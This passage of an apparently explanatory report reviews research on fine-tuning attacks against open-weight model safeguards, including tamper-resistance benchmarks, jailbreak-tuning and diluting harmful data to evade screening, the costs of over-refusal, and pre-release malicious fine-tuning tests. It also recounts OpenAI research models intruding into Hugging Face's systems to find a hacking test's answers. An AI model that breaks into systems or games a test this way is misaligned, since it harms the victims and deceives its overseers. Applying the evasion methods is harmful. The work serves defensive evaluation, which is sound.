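Qi and colleagues also looked into how TAR worked and found that, in the attacks that failed, the gradients were enormous during the first few steps. They suspect the resulting jumps in the weights broke the model. When they started the training more gently, the attack went smoothly. TAR seems to have made one common way of fine-tuning unstable, much as the image defences had deprived the attacker of a useful gradient. The biology knowledge must still have been in the weights, because training on harmless text brought it back. This weakness was easy to miss even for people looking for it, since Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen TAR's training objective specifically to avoid a defence that disrupted only the first few steps.

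Averaging also made TAR look stronger. The version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and reported the average result of 28 attacks. In the biology tests, 20 of the 28 used the same data and the same basic method with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and both largely broke the defence. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model's accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 65%. The average is about 28%, barely better than guessing, but an attacker would use one of the two that worked.

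Tamirisa and colleagues now claim resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, and they thank several of the researchers who re-tested their defence for useful discussions. Qi and colleagues accept that both defences may still make attacks harder in some cases. They studied only two methods, so they couldn't show how common these problems were.

### The same nine attacks on 21 models

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights under the same conditions. Sixteen were ordinary Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and five were versions of one Llama 3 model that other researchers had trained to resist attack.

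Two of the nine attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data, to imitate a customer who weakens its safeguards by accident. Six used harmful data, including three forms of the jailbreak-tuning that Murphy and colleagues had tried on commercial services. The last altered the model's internal representations as it ran, without changing its weights. For each pairing of a model and an attack, the researchers used an automated search to try 40 combinations of settings, for a total of 7,560 trials. They then picked the combination that made the model most harmful while reducing its general ability by no more than 10%.

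They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, in which a language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether it complies with the harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. They measured general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

All 21 models had worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the models. The attack on internal representations had comparatively little effect on the larger models. Even fine-tuning on harmless data raised the scores. Size gave no obvious protection in preliminary runs, where a model with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93.

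A determined attacker might do more damage than the scores show, because the search stopped at 40 settings and none of the nine attacks was abliteration. The scores are therefore good evidence that these models are easy to tamper with, but a low score would not have shown that a model was safe to release.

### Why the attacker has to keep a working model

The 10% limit matters because fine-tuning can make a model much less capable. Retraining all of Qwen3-8B's weights to make it as harmful as possible, with no limit, cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to help with anything, but it is unlikely to be much help to someone planning an attack, so counting it as a success would exaggerate the danger. With the limit, an attack on Qwen3-8B counts as a success only if the model still scores at least 53%.

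The 10% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Allowing a 20% loss made several models more harmful, and a real attacker might accept an even larger loss in subjects they don't need. Hossain and colleagues checked that MMLU-Pro was a reasonable stand-in for other tests. When an attack lowered it by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases, but none of these tests measures dangerous skills.

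The limit also compares each model with itself before the attack, so it doesn't count any capability the defence has already removed. The published TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the same Llama model without TAR. Under the limit, an attack on it had to preserve just 16%. TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than half. Part of that drop came from formatting, because the model often wrote out an answer when the test asked for a letter. More lenient marking raised its score to 24%.

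Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced Llama models' scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and attackers could still make the models harmful. T-Vaccine's developers measured usefulness after fine-tuning the model for a particular task, so their tests could have missed the drop. With CTRL, the training data or settings may have caused the drop, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered scores just as much.

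The harmfulness figures also depend on the grader. Under a second grader, a small model trained to reproduce the first one's scores, harmfulness averaged 0.41 across malicious attacks for the TAR model and 0.76 for the unprotected one. This gap makes TAR look considerably better than the 0.12 improvement in its worst case does. Someone deciding whether to release the weights should care more about the worst case, since the attacker chooses the attack.

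### A weak attacker and a strong one

Hossain and colleagues also implemented seven existing defences themselves and applied each to three models. No defence withstood all the attacks while leaving the model useful. But several of the defences were designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers added a test with an attacker who could fine-tune for at most 64 steps, on data of which only 2% was harmful.

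They searched for the defence settings that worked best against this attacker, then searched for the best attacks on the tuned defences. One of the defences was Booster, which trains a model so that a simulated step of harmful fine-tuning has less effect. Tuning Booster this way cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B under the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama 3 base model, the same procedure only reduced the score from 0.56 to 0.41. With a version of TAR, the score fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on another Llama model.

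Against a strong attacker, who had neither restriction, every configuration they tested scored 0.82 or higher, whether or not they had tuned the defence.

A developer could truthfully claim that tuned Booster protects Qwen3-8B well against brief fine-tuning on mostly harmless data. That might be useful to a company selling fine-tuning, because some customers include a few bad examples by accident, and others could do so deliberately, as Murphy and colleagues did when they diluted their harmful data to about 2% to get past providers' screening. The company would still have to either limit how long customers can train or test against longer attacks. Anyone who downloads the weights can train only on harmful examples for as long as they like. Publishing Qwen3-8B with Booster and saying that it "resists harmful fine-tuning" would therefore be misleading, even though the 0.07 is a real result.

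### Thousands of steps or several hundred?

Casper and colleagues point out that researchers often report that their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When outsiders test the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

Examples and steps are different units, because a model usually processes a batch of examples in each training step. With 32 examples in a batch, 10,000 examples take only 313 steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison with both figures in steps, which may make the gap look larger than it is. But the difference in units can't explain the whole gap, because TAR's developers had claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, and Qi and colleagues broke the defence with attacks of 1,000.

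Casper and colleagues' figure of several hundred steps is for methods that try to suppress knowledge or behaviour that a model has already learned. They discuss data filtering separately and accept that it can resist thousands of steps, which is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtered models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps. The difference makes sense because an attacker who faces TAR needs to uncover knowledge that is still in the weights, while one who faces a filtered model has to teach it the subject.

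The two figures also come from different kinds of tester. O'Brien and colleagues tested their own models, and five of them also helped write Casper and colleagues' paper. Their result fits what is known about how models learn, and fine-tuning on unrelated text undid TAR but not the filter. Still, a developer's measurement should carry less weight than one from outsiders who had tried hard to break the filter. The test also measured what a model knows about biology, so it doesn't show how long a refusal would last.

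Neither number of steps would cost much on a small model. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment at about $200, twice the upper limit that Maiwald and colleagues gave. At that rate of 2 cents a step, 300 steps would cost about $6. The same number of steps would be far more expensive on a model with trillions of weights. Readers can therefore tell little from a count of steps about who can afford an attack, unless the developer also gives the size of the model and of each batch.

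Most developers of leading open-weight models publish neither kind of figure. Casper and colleagues knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of malicious fine-tuning before release.

### What an honest claim has to state

The Booster result can serve as an example of a claim that a reader could check.

| The claim should state | For tuned Booster on Qwen3-8B |
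|---|---|
| Access | The attacker can fine-tune the model using LoRA |
| Budget | At most 64 steps, with 2% harmful data |
| Attacks tried | One kind of fine-tuning, with a search for the most harmful settings. The harmfulness score was 0.07, but at least 0.82 without the limits on steps and data |
| Who tested it | Hossain and colleagues, who did not invent Booster but tuned it against the same kind of attack |
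| Capability retained | The change in MMLU-Pro from adding the defence, and any further change after an attack |

The description of access should include what the attacker knows. Athalye and his co-authors found that researchers used labels such as "white-box" for different threat models. They recommend stating whether the attacker has the model's design, weights, training method and training data, and the random choices the model makes as it runs. For an open-weight model, the developer should assume that the attacker has the weights and knows how the defence works. The claim should also name the changes to the model that the tests covered, so that readers don't assume a result for fine-tuning also holds for abliteration.

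Researchers disagree about whether a claim of robustness should include the attacker's budget. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that an artificial limit on computing is meaningless, because a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. This is right for small image classifiers, where both attacks cost almost nothing. With open weights, a developer can only hope to make attacks more expensive, so the claim has to include the budget, preferably in money and with the number of repeated attempts. The budget also has to be large enough to deter some attackers.

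Qi and colleagues compare a claim of robustness to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common tools. The rating is useful to a shop whose alarm brings the police in ten minutes. Someone attacking a downloaded model has no such deadline, and can spend more time or money than the claim covers.

The attacks should include at least one that the testers designed for this defence, and the claim should report the result of the most successful attack. Testers should repeat each attack with different random seeds. They also need to measure the model during the attack, because an attacker can stop fine-tuning whenever the model is most useful to them. *TamperTest* tracks safety and general ability throughout the run, whereas most evaluations measure them only before and after.

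Someone other than the developer should run the tests, or at least be able to. Qi and colleagues could re-test TAR and RepNoise only because the developers had published their models and code. Complete code was available for four of the nine image defences in the 2018 study. Publishing models and code makes it easier for others to disprove a robustness claim, which is a good reason to take the claim more seriously.

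Finally, the capability tests have to cover the subjects closest to what the defence suppresses. In the second version of TAR's biology model, changing the format of the questions no longer brought back the suppressed knowledge. But Qi and colleagues found that this version had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions, a problem that a test of general knowledge could easily miss.

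## Does preparing for stronger attackers than exist waste capability?

Defences can make a model less useful. Qi and colleagues, for example, found that a TAR model had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Someone who thinks developers assume attackers that are too strong could argue that training a model to withstand an attacker that doesn't exist, or can't reach it, makes the model worse at ordinary work without any benefit to users. Raff and colleagues reasoned similarly when they advised most companies against building robust models.

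### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' image classifier on unaltered photographs by about eight percentage points. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that such a loss is unavoidable on a simple task they constructed.

The classifier has to predict whether an example's label is +1 or −1. It gets one strong clue, a number that equals the right label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.03 if the label is +1 and on −0.03 if it is −1. A single weak clue is almost worthless, but the average of all of them has the same sign as the label more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on it. An attacker who can change every number by 0.06 can move the weak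 clues' centre from 0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse, so that their average has the wrong sign more than 99% of the time. The strong clue is still right 95% of the time, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

A classifier that uses only the strong clue gets 95% right, with or without an attack. Doing better on ordinary examples means relying on the weak clues. If the strong clue is right with probability p and the classifier's error rate without an attack is e, its accuracy under attack is at most

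$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary examples can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

In 1,000 ordinary examples, the strong clue is wrong in 50. A classifier that makes only 10 errors can follow the strong clue in at most 10 of those 50, or a fifth. Under attack, the weak clues point the wrong way, and the strong clue is right in 950 examples. The classifier can't distinguish these from the ordinary examples where the strong clue was wrong, so it again follows the strong clue at most a fifth of the time. It therefore gets at most 190 of the 1,000 right.

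More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict is in the task itself. It is much less clear that real tasks are like this one. Tsipras and colleagues question the common assumption that, because people seem to be both accurate and robust, a classifier can be too. They point out that people do worse than models on some tests, possibly because the models use faint clues that people ignore. Even if a perfect classifier exists, they add, today's models may still depend on those clues and would lose accuracy without them. In their experiments, adversarial training improved accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, and lowered it only when there were many.

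A developer can also choose how much accuracy to give up. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's errors under attack into those it would make without the attack and those the attack causes. For Mądry and colleagues' classifier, the figures would be 12.7% and 41.5%. The paper's training method, TRADES, lets the developer reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

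### What safety training costs a language model

Language models can lose much more than eight percentage points. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open model that reasons at length before it answers, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Each refusal followed the same short piece of reasoning. The model almost stopped giving harmful answers, but its average score on tests of mathematics and graduate-level science fell by nearly half, to less than it was before the model learned to reason. Fine-tuning on SafeChain, a dataset of answers with longer reasoning, lowered the score less but also improved safety less.

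Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that training on refusals written by other models or people reduced the model's capability by pulling it away from its own way of reasoning. Before training, they had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, reword the reasoning and the refusals.

| Model and safety data | Reasoning score, before and after | Harmful answers, before and after |
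|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, short refusals | 63.4% → 32.5% | 60.4% → 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B, SafeChain | 63.4% → 56.3% | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| s1.1-7B, short refusals | 57.8% → 18.5% | 55.1% → 1.2% |
| s1.1-7B, the same refusals reworded | 57.8% → 48.7% | 55.1% → 1.9% |

The two models were given different reasoning tests, so only the changes within each model are comparable. Rewording avoided about three-quarters of the loss on the 7B model, which suggests that most of the loss came from the method and wasn't an unavoidable effect of refusing. But rewording also lowered the share of safe answers on a collection of jailbreaks, from 98.8% with the original refusals to 91.2%. With another safety dataset, STAR-1, rewording raised the reasoning score only from 40.7% to 44.1%.

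*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such remedies reduce the loss but leave a little of it. Researchers were still working on the problem in November 2026. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the safety tax as any drop in reasoning below the model's level before safety training, and proposes a form of reinforcement learning meant to avoid it.

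These experiments measure how much capability a model loses when it learns to refuse, a loss that even a developer who expects only weak attackers has to accept. The refusal training was also a short, separate stage at the end. Huang and colleagues call this a simplified version of how companies train reasoning models, and point out that DeepSeek intended R1's final stage to improve harmlessness and reasoning together. The losses at a large developer may be much smaller.

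In tamper-resistance experiments, some methods of preparing a model for strong attackers made it less capable. TAR more than halved a Llama model's score on a general test in *TamperBench*, and Kuo and colleagues' training against abliteration made a small Gemma model refuse some harmless requests.

### Training against changes no user can make

The argument also assumes that training against an attacker who doesn't exist brings no benefit. Two methods from 2024 are good evidence against this. Both simulate an attacker who makes small changes to the numbers inside a model, which someone who can only send prompts can't do.

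Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, changed a prompt's embeddings. Their program takes a harmful request and shifts each token's embedding in ten small steps, following the gradient towards a harmful answer. It keeps each shift below 5% to 10% of the length of an average embedding. It then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses in spite of the shift:

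$$\min_{\theta}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big]$$

Here f_θ is the probability that the model with weights θ gives an answer, x is the harmful request, δ is the shift, y is a refusal and ŷ is the harmful answer. The first part makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The second part uses ordinary requests x_u with good answers y_u to keep the model useful.

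Training uses the impossible attacker, which alters embeddings rather than text, to save computation. R2D2, an earlier method, searched for actual text that would get past the refusals, and each search took more than 2,500 passes through the model. The embedding attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes. One weight update took 26 minutes with R2D2 and about three seconds with the embedding attack, and the whole training needed at least 299 times less computation.

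Training on embedding attacks also protected models against attacks written in text. Against PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a jailbreak, a model trained with R2D2 failed 40% of the time and one trained on embedding attacks failed 10% of the time. A small Phi-3 model trained with a variant of the method resisted every attack in the main tests. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran that variant on a Gemma model without the simulated attacker, the model became no more robust, so the protection depended on the attacker.

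In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues trained models against a simulated attacker that changes the activations at layers inside the network, where the model may represent ideas more abstractly than in the embeddings. In an earlier version of latent adversarial training by Casper and three co-authors, also from 2024, the attacker only pushed the model away from the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues had the attacker aim for a particular harmful answer. It could alter the prompt's activations at four layers, with a separate limit on the size of the change at each.

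They combined this with embedding attacks and refusal training. For Llama 3 8B, the results were:

| Test | Original model | Refusal training alone | With both simulated attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks rewritten by another model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Text found with gradients | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Score on MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
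| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement against prefilling and gradient-based text. But it seems to have made the model weaker against PAIR, the attack here that most resembles a persistent user. Adding the simulated attackers cut PAIR's success rate to less than a quarter of its level with refusal training alone. The drawbacks were a drop of 2.6 percentage points on MMLU and two refusals per thousand harmless requests. In a similar experiment on Llama 2, R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes through the model as this training did.

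Knowledge tests can miss some of the lost capability because, as Xhonneux and colleagues point out, people usually run them without the formatting that marks the text as a conversation. The R2D2 model did well on these tests, but in conversation it refused the request "Tell me a story". If asked politely, it would tell the story and also answer some harmful requests. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so it had apparently learned to refuse commands. The embedding-trained models refused far fewer harmless requests than R2D2.

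Both teams tested their own methods on small models, and Xhonneux and colleagues used only 40 harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts that jailbroke their Llama 3 model, though they think their automatic grader counted many failed attacks as successes. Outsiders who design attacks for these defences still need to confirm both teams' numbers. Nasr and colleagues designed such attacks for Circuit Breakers, which also works on a model's activations, and got past it every time.

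Later research has built on the idea more than it has re-tested it. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a method called MixAT improved the results by adding some real text attacks to the embedding attacks, with a similar running time. It also cites a finding by Fu and colleagues that training on short adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to the end of a prompt, can protect against much longer ones. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses a greatly simplified model to try to explain mathematically why training on altered embeddings prepares a model for text attacks.

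Simulating an attacker who will never appear can still be worthwhile if the training helps against the attackers who do. TAR doesn't meet that standard on a hosted model, because it gave no clear protection against prefilling and the model lost much of its general ability. A provider that doesn't sell fine-tuning would be accepting that loss only as protection in case its weights were stolen. Open-weight models do face the attacker TAR prepares for, and the right criticism there is that TAR doesn't stop them.

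### A million requests a day

False refusals are easy to underestimate because almost everyone who uses a model is harmless. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. A change that made it refuse an extra 1% of harmless requests would block 9,990 of them a day. Even if the change also blocked all 1,000 harmful requests, about ten of every eleven extra refusals would be mistakes.

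Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the harmful requests are. Let c be the cost of one false refusal and H the harm from one successful harmful request. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, f is the increase in false refusals and b is the extra share of harmful requests that the change stops, it pays off when

$$\frac{H}{c} > \frac{f\,(1-h)}{b\,h}$$

| Extra share of harmful requests stopped | Required H/c if false refusals rise by 1 point | Required H/c if they rise by 0.05 points |
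|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 5 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 50 |

If a false refusal costs an honest user a dollar's worth of time, the extra point of false refusals costs $9,990 a day. If a typical harmful request led to $5 of harm, such as slightly more convincing spam, stopping all 1,000 would save only $5,000, which is less than the false refusals cost. But if each request carried an expected harm of $1,000, stopping ten would cover the cost. A one-in-ten-million chance of contributing to a $10 billion disaster is enough to give a request that expected harm.

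Few harmful requests are that serious, though. If only one of the thousand is, stopping it saves $1,000 a day, about a tenth of what the false refusals cost. The developer would do better to be strict only about the dangerous subject. If 1% of the harmless requests are about biology, raising the false refusal rate by one percentage point in biology alone blocks about 100 of them a day, costing $100. Anthropic takes this approach with its Constitutional Classifiers, which concentrate on weapons, and the newer version refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

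The dollar figures are invented, and nobody knows the real value of H for a request about a virus to within a factor of ten, or perhaps even a thousand. The calculation also treats a refusal as final, but users can often reword a request and get an answer. This lowers c when the user is honest and b when the user is malicious.

### What refusals cost Hugging Face

A dollar may be about right for a student who has to rephrase a question, but it is far too low for someone in an emergency. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's models were inside Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to a hacking test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. Hugging Face didn't know this when it started investigating. It had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted language models to work out what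 the intruder had done.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that investigators first sent the logs to leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' guardrails, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code. The investigators then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

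That statement doesn't name the hosted models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" according to the longer technical account Hugging Face published on 27 July.

Neither description shows whether the models' own training or an external filter was responsible. A filter is at least plausible for Fable, because Anthropic built a safety margin into its classifiers. If filters caused most of the trouble, weaker safety training would not have helped the investigators much. The provider could have helped by loosening the filters for a vetted customer, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

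Hugging Face says that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need one. That is sensible, but a small company may not have the hardware. The case is a single incident with no count of how many requests the hosted models refused, so we can't infer from it how often defenders run into this problem. It shows that c can be very large for the people whose work most resembles an attack.

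### When anyone can remove the refusals

Extra refusals stop fewer attackers on an open-weight model, because some will use a copy without refusals. If nine in ten of the people behind the 1,000 harmful requests switch to an altered copy, a stricter model can stop at most 100 requests a day. If the stricter model also adds one percentage point of false refusals, H would have to be about 100 times c for the change to be worthwhile, even if it stopped every harmful request from the people who didn't switch.

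Whether users switch probably also depends on how much is at stake. Someone who wants a rude poem may give up after a refusal, but someone planning a serious attack has good reason to spend an evening finding an altered copy. Refusals in released weights are therefore least likely to stop the requests that could justify a high rate of false refusals.

Honest users can also switch to an altered copy that refuses nothing. If half of them do, the number of false refusals falls by half, and so does the required ratio. But a business may not want to give its customers a model without refusals, and a careful security team might not trust a stranger's copy because of the infected uploads that ThreatRoundup described. These users would keep the official version and still get false refusals.

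CAISI's tests had shown that GLM-5.2 rarely refused requests, which is partly why it was useful to Hugging Face. Had Z.ai trained it to refuse anything that looked like an exploit, the investigators could still have removed the refusals themselves, though this would have taken time. If Z.ai had also made the refusals permanent, the investigators would have had no way around them. Successful tamper resistance would preserve false refusals along with correct ones, so the developer would have to reduce the false refusals before publishing the weights.

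## How should a developer choose the attacker to assume before release?

A developer simulates an attacker in safety training, so that the model learns to resist it, and again in testing before release, to find out what an outsider could make the model do. The two attackers can differ. Training against a stronger attacker changes the model that every customer uses, and may add false refusals or make the model less capable. Testing with a stronger one takes only more staff time and computing, because testers work on a copy that they can delete afterwards.

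The provider of a hosted model could therefore train it to withstand attacks made through prompts, then have its own staff fine-tune a copy until it refuses nothing. If that copy is good at planning attacks, the provider doesn't have to retrain the model, but it has learned how much safety depends on its filters, bans and server security. The same result matters more for an open-weight model, because anyone can do the same fine-tuning after release.

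### What tampering shows about prompts

Engineers design buildings to carry several times the load they expect. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to language models. Testers can't try every prompt, since there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. The best prompt attack they find is therefore only a lower limit on how well a later attack could work. Testers could get a more cautious estimate by tampering with a copy of the model.

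The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used eight methods to suppress its knowledge of dangerous biology. They saved eight versions of the model for each method and added a published TAR model, for a total of 65. They attacked each one in 11 ways. Five of the attacks used prompts, and six changed the model's activations or weights. The fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps and 128 examples. These are the scores on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%, for the best version from some of the methods:

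| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. AISI then tried its own prompt attack, which it had withheld from the researchers who built the defences, and fine-tuning recovered at least as much on 60 models. A developer who had fine-tuned a copy for a few steps would usually not have underestimated what an unfamiliar prompt attack could recover.

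A safe estimate can also be much too high. Against representation rerouting, prompts raised the score by 2 percentage points and tampering raised it by 40. A provider that looked only at the second figure might withhold a hosted model, or make it less useful with further training, to prevent prompt attacks that no one has found. Milder forms of tampering were more useful for prediction. Models that recovered more knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless text, or after having some of their weights removed, also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts. Che and colleagues used a formula to predict the result of the worst prompt attack from the results of other prompt attacks. Adding tampering results to the formula modestly improved the correlation between prediction and result, from 0.77 to 0.83.

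All 65 models came from one small Llama model, and just eight methods produced 64 of them, so the 64 successes are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers also tested nine models trained to resist jailbreaks. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether success with one predicted success with the other.

The effort involved is a poor reason to skip such tests. In these experiments, tampering took less computation than the leading prompt attacks. Hossain and colleagues have since packaged many tampering attacks into a toolkit that other developers can use. Yet Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3, both open-weight models, didn't include tampering.

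### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI assumed a much more capable attacker, with technical skill, good reinforcement learning systems, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could train the released one much further. OpenAI's researchers simulated this attacker using the company's best training methods, and called the procedure malicious fine-tuning.

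The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while working on problems from public and internal datasets. In some problems, gpt-oss had to find errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a terminal and a web browser, but the researchers blocked sites that contained the solutions.

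| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the fine-tuning | Large gains on many tests | A slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one test and worse on the company's others; about equal on outside tests | No better on any test |
| Compared with open-weight models | Generally the best, and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web search on the outside tests | Not compared |
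| Compared with people | Better than experts at long written answers, worse at finding faults in protocols | No measured human score |

The biology gains came mostly from removing the model's refusals and from web search, so someone with a copy whose refusals had been removed and an ordinary search tool might get much of the same benefit for far less than a million dollars. In the hacking tests, the model had never refused anything, and it failed for more general reasons, such as poor time management or stopping too early. On simulated networks, both it and o3 failed every task without hints.

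Repeated attempts could make up for some of this weakness. The researchers estimated that someone who let the model try each professional-level challenge 367 times would solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be practical for an attacker searching published code for flaws on a private machine, but would be a poor plan for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a company's network.

Even this test may have underestimated what an attacker could do. OpenAI acknowledges that its training sets were small, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that its tools were basic. It also didn't try putting back the biology documents it had filtered out of the original training data.

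### Marginal risk

OpenAI then used two comparisons to decide how much ability was too much. The first was with a fixed level on its own scale, "High", which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall.

The other comparison was about marginal risk, the measure Moonshot later used to defend Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone could already download DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and on most of the biology tests at least one of them scored about as well as the gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little biological capability without greatly advancing what was available, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The comparison was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, because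 OpenAI had fine-tuned its own model for harm but not the others.

The case for judging a release by its marginal risk is strong when the comparison with existing models is sound. If an equally dangerous model is already on Hugging Face, withholding a new one deprives honest users of it and hardly inconveniences an attacker. But every release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous skill, a score of 60 would be alarming, and developers regard 4 points as a small increase. Five successive releases could each add 4 points and together raise the score to 60, even though each developer truthfully reported a small marginal risk.

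OpenAI warned that a series of open releases could push the frontier to dangerous levels without any one clear jump, so it considered absolute risk as well as the risk added beyond models already available. Because gpt-oss passed both tests, OpenAI did not have to choose between them. The tests will conflict when a model is above the fixed level of absolute risk but no more dangerous than one already available.

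Open models have improved quickly enough to make this a practical concern. In July 2026, a month after GLM-5.2's release, Kimi K3 overtook it at hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing exploits, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, and got six steps further on average in a simulated attack on a company network. A developer who used Kimi K3 as the baseline in August would have had more room to release a capable model than one who used GLM-5.2 a month earlier.

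A company's fixed threshold can also move. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* defines its thresholds by how much a model helps beyond publicly available research and tools. Once someone publishes a capable open model, it becomes one of those tools, so the next model has to be more dangerous to cross the same threshold. A developer could prevent this by comparing each model with the research and tools available on a fixed date, such as January 2025.

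Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, also call OpenAI's comparison a moving target and object that the company relied on its own framework without external oversight. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, helped with the outside tests but had no say over the release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability and published no comparable tests.

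Hosted models make the baseline harder to define. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from a hosted model by jailbreaking it or splitting up a task. If attackers can't reliably get past a hosted model's safeguards, treating its full ability as already available makes a new open release look less risky than it is. Comparison with a hosted model helps measure a release's capability, but developers should estimate marginal risk mainly by comparison with models that attackers can run without safeguards.

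A full comparison would also include what a release adds to defence. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 is good evidence that defenders benefit, but the company has skilled staff and powerful machines that most hospitals lack.

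### Release tests in 2026

Few tests since gpt-oss have assumed such a strong attacker.

| Model | Tester | What the attacker does in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Retrains the model for biology and hacking | About as capable as o3 in biology, no better in hacking |
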